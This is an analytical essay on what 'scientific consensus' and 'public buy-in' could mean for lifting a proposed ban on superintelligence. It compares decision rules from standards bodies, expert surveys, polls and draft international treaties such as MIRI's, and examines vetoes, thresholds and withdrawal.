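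A chair can also find rough consensus with five people in favour and 100 against. In Resnick's example, an engineer loses an argument about an algorithm and recruits 100 people, some from his company's sales department, to write in on his side. Their number does not matter because they add nothing to an objection the group has already answered. But Resnick also holds that a proposal met with "complete apathy" has no consensus, so the chair cannot rely on silence alone. Anyone who thinks the chair has misjudged can appeal.

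In a Delphi study, experts rate statements anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Organisers who want a yes-or-no result set a threshold for agreement, often between 70 and 80 percent. Dissenting ratings are only counted, so nobody has to judge the objections behind them.

Some Delphi studies do not look for agreement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel gave 18 of them a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But when each expert named three main concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8 per cent.

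The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 195 governments. Scientists write its reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, meaning that no government objects. An objecting government can often get a sentence changed or dropped, as long as the scientists accept that the new wording fits the underlying report. In 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. If governments cannot reach consensus, the IPCC's rules require an explanation of the differing views.

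| Body | What counts as agreement | Does silence count as consent? | Who judges an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | No sustained opposition from an important interest | Yes | The committee's leaders |
| IETF | The group has answered every technical objection | No, if nobody actively supports the proposal or an objection has no answer | The working group's chair, subject to appeal |
| Delphi panel with a threshold | A fixed share of the ratings | Usually neither way, because people who skip a round drop out of the count | Nobody |
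| IPCC summary | No government objects to the line | Yes | The governments, with the scientists checking accuracy |

Rough consensus is attractive for a question about safety, since one sound objection should outweigh a thousand careless approvals. But it also gives the chair enormous power. The IETF can accept this because companies may ignore its standards and engineers can replace a bad one. A chair who wrongly lifted a ban on superintelligence might not be able to undo the mistake.

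Governments and scientists have already had to choose such a chair for a related task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a synthesis of research that several governments support. Its disclaimer gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" and states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of its contributors or of those governments. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Statement. If he also judged when a ban should end, its opponents would complain that the judge came from the other side, and its supporters would say the same of a chair from an AI company.

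### What researchers' answers would mean for a ban

The newest large survey of AI researchers is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 by AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016. The answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about a tenth replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

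Respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51 per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

These answers are about AI in general, so they are only a proxy for a judgment that developers would build superintelligence safely. Suppose we count a researcher who puts the probability below 10 per cent as saying that it is safe enough. That is a very generous standard, which no engineer would accept for a dam. The last column uses a limit of 25 per cent instead. The numbers of people are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

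| Test for lifting the ban | Yes answers needed | Limit of 10 per cent: 730 yes | Limit of 25 per cent: 1,102 yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody who answered disagrees | 1,489 | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Majority of answers | 745 | Ban stays | Test met |
| Two thirds of answers | 993 | Ban stays | Test met |
| Three quarters of answers | 1,117 | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Majority of everyone invited | 9,938 | Ban stays | Ban stays |

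If the limit for acceptable risk is 10 per cent, support among the researchers falls about 15 people short of a simple majority for lifting the ban. If the limit is 25 per cent, support passes two-thirds but falls about 15 people short of three-quarters. The level of risk that counts as safe therefore matters as much as the voting rule, and the Statement specifies neither.

A chair who followed ISO's wording would probably find sustained opposition among the 26 per cent, if they kept that view after hearing the other side. A chair who followed the IETF would look for unanswered objections, and could do little with the percentages because the researchers gave no reasons. One such objection might be the finding in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose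 AI. If that were still true and the chair thought it mattered, the ban would stay even if 98 per cent of researchers thought the risk was small. But thezvi argues that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If so, a chair who insisted on guarantees would never lift the ban.

Under the IPCC's procedure, governments would decide, regardless of the survey, whether to approve a sentence such as "experts agree that developers can build superintelligence safely". A single government could hold it up.

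The same answers would not be enough to start a ban under the stricter tests either. Only 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, a bare majority and well short of two thirds. They were also divided over how fast AI should develop over the next five years. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster than now, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent chose slower. A company could truthfully report that 63 per cent did not want AI to slow down, and a campaigner that 63 per cent did not want it to speed up, because both figures include the 29 per cent who chose the current pace.

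In a newer, much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. Playtech also reports that 5.9 per cent, or about six people, thought superintelligence already existed. A rule that required every scientist to agree would make it hard to establish whether anyone had broken the ban, let alone whether to lift it.

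### The researchers who did not reply

The last row of the table above shows what happens when silence counts against lifting. Even if all 1,489 researchers had put the risk at zero, they would have made up only about 7 per cent of the people invited. The true share is a little higher because some invitations went to people who did not qualify, but no plausible correction brings it near half. Under this test, a low response rate would keep the ban in place whatever researchers thought.

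Studies of scientific consensus usually leave out those who take no position. The best-known figure for climate science comes from John Cook and colleagues, who in 2013 classified the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About 97 per cent of the abstracts that took a position agreed that humans are causing global warming, but two thirds of all the abstracts took none, so about a third of the total agreed. Leaving out papers that had no reason to restate a familiar fact makes sense, but leaving out researchers who don't know whether superintelligence would be safe is harder to justify, because their uncertainty is evidence on the question.

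Some people who did not answer had strong opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey. He thought that many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the results, he is one of the thousands who did not take part. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

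In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Within each group, though, worried researchers may still have been more likely to answer.

The wording of a question also affects how many people seem to agree. In 2023 the share of researchers who gave extinction or something as bad at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent across versions of the question, according to the 2024 version of the same paper. AI Impacts defends its method in its *FAQ* by pointing out that three of the four versions had the same median, 5 per cent, and the fourth had 10. The median fairly summarises what researchers believe, but a consensus test depends on how many people fall on each side of a threshold. On these figures, a test requiring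 a majority to see a risk of 10 per cent or more would have passed with one wording and failed with another.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk when an open survey question asked what worried them most. This does not contradict AI Impacts' results, because a person can think a catastrophe is 10 per cent likely and worry more about something that is already happening. But if a treaty body treated everyone who did not mention existential risk as having no objection to lifting a ban, it could report 97 per cent agreement.

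### Who counts as a scientist?

Each rule gives people a different reason to shrink or enlarge the group of recognised scientists. Suppose that of 100 such scientists, 60 would lift the ban, 10 object and 30 are uncommitted.

- If one objection keeps the ban, those who want to lift it must get all ten objectors removed. Supporters of the ban need only keep one of them in.
- If three quarters of all the scientists must say yes, removing any 20 of the 40 who have not said yes is enough, because 60 is three quarters of 80. The uncommitted are the easiest to remove, since they are the least likely to protest.
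- If three quarters of those who take a side must say yes, the ban would already fail, by 60 to 10. Its supporters would have to find 11 more scientists willing to vote no.
- Under rough consensus, recruiting or removing people should not matter, because the objections stay on the table. Both sides would compete to choose the chair instead.

The hardest question is whether to count employees of AI companies toward a scientific consensus. They know the most about the newest systems, but they stand to gain if the ban ends, which is a good reason to exclude them. However, the companies also employ some of the people most afraid of the technology. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

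Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews that month with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, put it at about 50 per cent. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. Still, a rule that excluded company staff to keep out people with a financial interest in lifting the ban would also exclude these objectors.

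A definition of "expert" can exclude company staff without mentioning them. AI Impacts invited people who had published at academic venues, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less there. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, did work related to AI, and had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, according to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*. Hinton and Bengio would not have qualified because they live in Canada.

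The panel of Saeri and colleagues was broader and included staff from RAND, South Korea's AI safety institute, a telecoms company and a bank. Such a panel can judge how AI might damage society, but many of its members would be unable to check whether a particular method keeps a superintelligence under control.

The result can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent on average. Researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent. The wording differed slightly, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, but a treaty body that invited volunteers would also get a self-selected group.

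A ban would also change who the experts are. Researchers who most wanted to build superintelligence might move to other work or to countries outside the treaty, and those who stayed might mostly study its dangers. There could then be a consensus against lifting the ban partly because it had driven the optimists out. A treaty could fix the list of experts on the day the ban starts, but after twenty years much of that list would be out of date.

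### What would strong public buy-in be?

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there is "scientific agreement" that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100. If so, he counted the 31 per cent who were unsure or chose an answer in between as opponents of a race. Counting only stated support gives 64 per cent.

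Some of the 64 per cent who supported a ban until scientists agree might accept superintelligence once scientists did, while others might still refuse because they fear for their jobs or dislike the idea. The poll does not distinguish between these groups, so a new poll would be needed to test the second condition after the first was met.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, summarised the same result as support for waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe and controllable". Scientists can agree that something is safe enough without proving it, so people who had asked for proof could reasonably say that their condition was still unmet.

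Suppose that after scientists reach consensus, a poll of 1,000 people finds 450 in favour of lifting the ban, 300 against and 250 who don't know. If strong buy-in means 60 per cent of those with an opinion, the condition is met exactly, since 450 is 60 per cent of 750. If it means 60 per cent of everyone polled, support falls 150 people short. Some of the 250 would choose a side if the poll didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, so a change to the questionnaire could end the ban even if nobody changed their mind.

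Italians can repeal a law by referendum, but the result is valid only if more than half of the electorate takes part, so silence counts against repeal. In June 2025 all five proposals on the ballot won a majority of the votes cast, but none took effect because turnout was about 30 per cent. Under such a rule, opponents of repeal do better by staying at home than by voting no, and the governing parties had encouraged people to abstain. If a superintelligence ban could be ended only by a referendum with the same quorum, its supporters could use the same tactic.

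Later polls suggest that public buy-in is some way off, at least in the United States. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents in a September 2026 poll saw a moderate risk of that outcome. This is weaker evidence than answers to a question about a ban, because a person can see the risk and still want to take it. Portfolio reports that in Pew's survey only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts surveyed.

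The answer could be different elsewhere. PC Gamer, summarising a Stanford report, names Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore as the most optimistic countries about AI. If buy-in meant support from the world's population as a whole, optimists in Asia could outvote worried Americans. If every country's public had to agree, the ban would last until the most worried country agreed to lift it.

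Even with a fair question and agreement on whose opinion counts, the parties would still have to settle when to poll. Public opinion changes from month to month, so a government that wanted the ban lifted could commission polls until one showed enough support. A treaty could prevent this by requiring enough support in, say, three polls held a year apart with the same wording. Supporters of the ban would then need only one of the three to fall short to keep it.

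## Which governments could block the end of a superintelligence ban?

Even if scientists and the public met both of the Statement's conditions, the ban would stand until governments decided to end it. The treaty's decision rules would determine which governments could block that decision.

The fullest written proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and joined by nearly every other state. Only the United States or China could keep the ban in force alone.

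### The draft agreement

The draft prohibits AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training, and requires approval for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in a monitored facility. Governments must also stop research that would make powerful systems much cheaper to train.

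Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Governments would have to amend the treaty before anyone could legally build such a system, even if scientists agreed that it would never use that ability.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, makes the main decisions. Article III requires consensus for all the council's "proactive" decisions, and without it "the proposed changes are not adopted". A technical body under a Director-General maintains the limits and coordinates monitoring, and each council member can veto that body's decisions.

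| Decision | Who takes it | If one council member does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Routine change to a limit | Technical body | The change probably stands |
| Exemption for a use considered safe | Technical body | The exemption stands |
| Emergency change to a limit | Director-General, immediately | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The run cannot start |
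| Amendment, including one that ends the ban | Council | Depends on what "consensus" means |

The first row includes "probably" because Article III has the technical body "propose" changes, while Articles IV and XIV let it make changes, subject to a veto.

The draft does not define consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the rule "unanimous consensus", which leaves open whether a member must explicitly agree. This would matter if one government stopped attending, as the Soviet Union did at the Security Council in 1950. The article sets no quorum, so if silence counted as consent, the other member could end the ban by itself.

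Tightening the limits is easier than loosening them, but only for the first 30 days. The Director-General can change a limit at once where "inaction poses a security risk". This wording also covers loosening a limit, though a security risk would rarely be a reason to allow larger training runs. After 30 days the change needs the council's approval, so any one member can undo it by withholding approval. The United States and China would therefore each be able to block both the end of the ban and any permanent tightening of it.

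The treaty has unlimited duration. All parties could attend a conference to review it every three years, but only the council could change the text. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. If the United States and China agreed to end the ban, the remaining parties could not keep it in force.

The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions are in the commentary, not in the treaty's fifteen articles, so a council member could accept that all of them had been met and still refuse to amend the treaty.

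The consensus rule also covers decisions that keep the ban working. The council has to approve inspections of suspected sites, so either member could block an inspection on its own territory. The council also appoints the Director-General to a four-year term. If the members could not agree on a successor, the post could fall vacant, as the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body did, and nobody could make emergency changes. The ban would still be law, but enforcement would be weaker, much as with the restored sanctions on Iran.

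### How other proposals divide the power

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains another draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is undated but probably older. The writers caution that they are not "well-versed in international law". Under Article III, the council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected ones. On technical changes, such as a higher limit on training, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting.

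If all 15 council members voted, it would take eight to stop a change, so the United States and China could not do it even together. But the council also needs ten members present, two thirds of the total, so six governments could block a change by staying away, though not by attending and voting no. Inspections would need only a majority, so no government could veto inspections of its own sites.

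The United States and China would find it harder to join a treaty if other governments could outvote them. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because they think the agreement will be more flexible if fewer governments must consent to changes. Their council can expand, but under the consensus rule each new member would also have a veto.

A newer proposal reverses the default. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training computation. The agreement would end after five years. Before then, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could agree to extend the cap for two years or to terminate it.

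Finke does not say what happens if they agree on neither, but an agreement written to end after five years presumably lapses. If an extension needed everyone's consent, any one of the 33 signatories could end the ban at that point by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could decide instead if unanimity seemed unattainable.

Finke also examined how governments can leave or end eight treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mostly cover a government that wants to leave before then. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) relies on regular review, with a conference at least once a year, but a review changes nothing unless the parties also have a rule for acting on it.

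### One hundred parties and five rules

Suppose that 100 states have joined a treaty on superintelligence. Twenty are AI producers, meaning that companies there train advanced systems. The treaty could use any of five rules for lifting a ban:

- Consensus: all 100 parties must accept. If a treaty has no clause on ending it, general treaty law usually has the same effect, since the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows termination "by consent of all the parties".
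- Three quarters: 75 parties must vote yes.
- Double majority, on the model of the Montreal Protocol: 67 parties must vote yes, including 11 of the 20 producers and 41 of the other 80.
- Two-member council: the United States and China must both agree, and nobody else votes.
- Reverse consensus: once an independent body finds that developers can build superintelligence safely, the ban ends unless all 100 parties vote to keep it.

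The same rules can govern a proposal to impose a ban or renew an expiring one. Under reverse consensus, a finding of danger would start or extend the ban unless all 100 parties voted against it. The table assumes that everyone entitled to vote does so.

| Rule | Fewest parties that can stop lifting | Fewest that can stop imposing | Fewest that can stop renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
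| Three quarters | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Double majority | 10 producers | 10 producers | 10 producers |
| Two-member council | 1 of the 2 members | 1 of the 2 members | 1 of the 2 members |
| *Who gains from deadlock under these four rules* | *Supporters of the ban* | *Opponents of the ban* | *Opponents of the ban* |
| Reverse consensus | All 100 | All 100 | All 100 |
| *Who gains from deadlock under reverse consensus* | *Opponents of the ban* | *Supporters of the ban* | *Supporters of the ban* |

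Ten producers are the smallest group that can block a proposal under the double majority, but any 34 parties could also block one, as could 40 non-producers.

Now suppose that 70 of the 100 parties support a ban and 30 oppose it, and that only 8 of the 20 producers are among the supporters. Under the first three rules, the 70 can neither impose a ban nor renew one that is about to expire, because they are five votes short of three quarters and have too few producers for the double majority. But the 30 cannot lift an existing ban that has no end date. Under the council rule, the other 98 governments' views would not count, and if the United States and China disagreed, the default would again apply.

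Reverse consensus would let the 70 impose or renew a ban as soon as the independent body found danger. If it found safety, any one of the 30 could end the ban by not voting to keep it, even if the other 99 did. Both sides would therefore put most of their effort into influencing that body.

Consensus becomes much harder to reach as the number of parties grows. If each government were 99 per cent likely to accept a sound proposal to lift the ban, and each decided independently, two governments would both accept it 98 per cent of the time, but 100 governments would all accept it only about 37 per cent of the time. The 37 per cent figure is probably too low because governments influence one another, but a single holdout among 100 would still not be surprising.

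The double majority depends on who counts as a producer. Producers would become harder to identify during a long ban, because nobody would legally be training the most advanced systems. The treaty could instead count AI chips, which governments would already have to register under MIRI's draft. But a government could then qualify as a producer by building data centres.

### Should one government be able to keep the ban?

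Critics object that a high bar for lifting a temporary ban can make it permanent. Finke notes that restrictions without agreed conditions for ending them may continue after the danger has gone. Those who benefit from the restrictions may also work to preserve them, just as companies would work to get them lifted. Supporters of the whaling moratorium, for example, presented it as provisional, but it is still in force.

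Scher and colleagues accept that the halt could last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could still end the ban early if they found alignment easier than expected and both council members agreed. This addresses the worry that nobody could end the ban, but not the worry that one government would refuse to end it.

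A government could refuse to end the ban for reasons unrelated to safety. Finke estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues list losing this lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. China might prefer a continued freeze to a race it expected to lose, even if it believed superintelligence was safe. The United States might hold out for a trade concession, as Brazil did over the moratorium on e-commerce duties.

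Defenders of the veto can reply that a government that blocks the end of the ban remains bound by it too. That gives the government some reason to be honest, but less if it expects its rival to gain more from superintelligence than it would.

Under other treaties, governments can escape a veto by leaving, as Japan left the whaling commission. MIRI's draft makes leaving much harder, because a state that withdraws has to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable, and other parties may use sabotage or military force if it tries to build superintelligence. These measures are meant to stop governments from racing to build it, but they also give more power to any government that unreasonably refuses to lift the ban.

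The main argument for a high bar, as with whaling, is that governments can still end a ban that has lasted too long but may be unable to undo an unsafe release.

Suppose that the two council members each judge correctly nine times in ten whether superintelligence is safe, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree to lift the ban, they will wrongly lift it 1 per cent of the time when superintelligence is unsafe, and wrongly keep it 19 per cent of the time when it is safe. If either could lift the ban alone, these figures would be reversed.

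If governments voted every year with the same chances of error each time, the chance of lifting the ban too early at some point in twenty years would be about 18 per cent, and the chance of wrongly keeping it through two votes in a row would be under 4 per cent. A high bar for lifting the ban would then be less permanent than critics fear and less safe than defenders hope. But these figures assume that governments' errors in one year are independent of their errors in other years. A government that refuses because of rivalry will probably refuse every year, and one that has misunderstood the danger may go on misunderstanding it.

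Critics also answer that delay does irreversible harm, because if superintelligence would have led to cures, some patients will die waiting for them. Defenders can point out that MIRI's draft permits narrower AI for drug discovery and diagnosis, and lets the technical body exempt medical systems even from the limit on large training runs. These provisions would recover some of the benefits, though a council member could also veto the exemptions.

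The case for making the ban hard to end also depends on whether the ban is working. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence despite the agreement and the danger of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If a secret project seemed likely to succeed, keeping the ban would no longer be the obviously cautious choice.

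### What a voting rule cannot prevent

A government that loses a vote can withdraw. MIRI's draft allows this when "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests, with 12 months' notice. Finke would require only four months. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond to an outsider that had begun to build one. A four-month notice period is in the shortest third of the 86 agreements that an earlier study compared.

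During the notice period, the departing government is supposed to help inspectors remove its chips, but a government that has decided to race has little reason to do so. Scher and colleagues admit this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The draft also has an odd gap. If the United States or China withdrew, the other would apparently be the only council member and could change the treaty as it liked.

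Sometimes one withdrawal ends a treaty for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns. Any party could end it by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. The limits expired for all parties at the end of 1936, including those that wanted to keep them.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI chips. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving their licences. The second design would build affirmation-based consensus into hardware, because a government could disable another's data centres by not replying.

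Governments can also break a ban in secret. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. Their proposal therefore relies on sales records, whistleblowers and each government's own spies as well as inspections. Rules for lifting the ban don't affect a government that is already ignoring it, though a very high bar for lifting it may make cheating more tempting.

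A limit on computation can also become weaker without any vote. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. If this continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could produce a system that now takes 10²⁴. Developers could do runs just below 10²² FLOP without telling anybody.

The limit on chips would weaken too. To keep pace with better methods for four years, governments would have to cut it from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to start monitoring ordinary people's machines. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. They would have to work well, because a single new method can equal years of progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language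 models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

If algorithms kept improving, a government that wanted a looser ban could get one without winning a vote, by refusing to tighten the limit and waiting. Under MIRI's draft, either council member could do this.

### Making the ban easier to tighten than to loosen

Treaty drafters could set a low voting threshold for tightening the limits and a high one for loosening them. If a treaty with 100 parties required 51 votes to tighten the limits and 75 to loosen them, it would take 50 parties to block a stricter limit and 26 to block a looser one. Supporters of the ban could then tighten the limits quickly as algorithms improved, and a small group of opponents could not stop them.

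Such a rule can lock in a mistake. Suppose 51 parties cut the training limit tenfold after a frightening incident, and the fear later turns out to be exaggerated. If 74 parties then want to restore the old limit, they are one vote short.

The rule could also deter producers, the states whose membership matters most, from joining, because the 80 non-producers could tighten the limits without any producer's support. Finke argues that governments are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little control over their own affairs, especially if other members cannot shut down those governments' chips. Drafters could require a majority of producers for tightening too, but then ten producers could again block stricter limits.

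MIRI's draft would pressure countries to join. Only parties could run large clusters of AI chips, and governments would by default refuse to sell chips to anyone else. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans put similar pressure on governments. These restrictions would probably persuade most countries, but they could not bring in the United States and China, because those two governments would have to enforce them. They would join only on terms that each could accept, which probably explains why the draft gives each of them a veto.

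An automatic rule would avoid repeated fights over tightening. The limit could fall to a third of its level each year unless three quarters of the parties voted to stop the cut. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the ban would stay equally strict in practice. If they improved more slowly, the ban would spread to harmless systems until 75 governments agreed to stop the cuts. After four years, the limit would have dropped from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²², which 16 H100s can reach in a week.

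Drafters could instead strengthen the Director-General's emergency power, so that a stricter limit lasted for a year unless both council members rejected it. One member alone could no longer cancel it after 30 days. But the choice of Director-General would matter more, and either government could refuse any candidate it considered too strict.

A time limit may persuade hesitant governments to join. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. By then, governments that would not have accepted a permanent treaty in 1968 had seen how it worked. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed one extension of up to five years, and the two governments used it in 2021. The treaty has since expired.

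A superintelligence treaty could also make the ban easier to lift over time. Lifting it could require all 100 parties to agree for the first ten years, and three quarters of them after that. Governments that feared a permanent veto would know that it ended after ten years, and supporters of the ban would have ten years of research before they needed 26 votes to keep it. But governments that wanted the ban lifted might stop negotiating in the ninth year and wait for the easier rule. Finke has a related worry that developers who expect restrictions to end on a fixed date can spend the remaining time preparing to expand immediately afterward.
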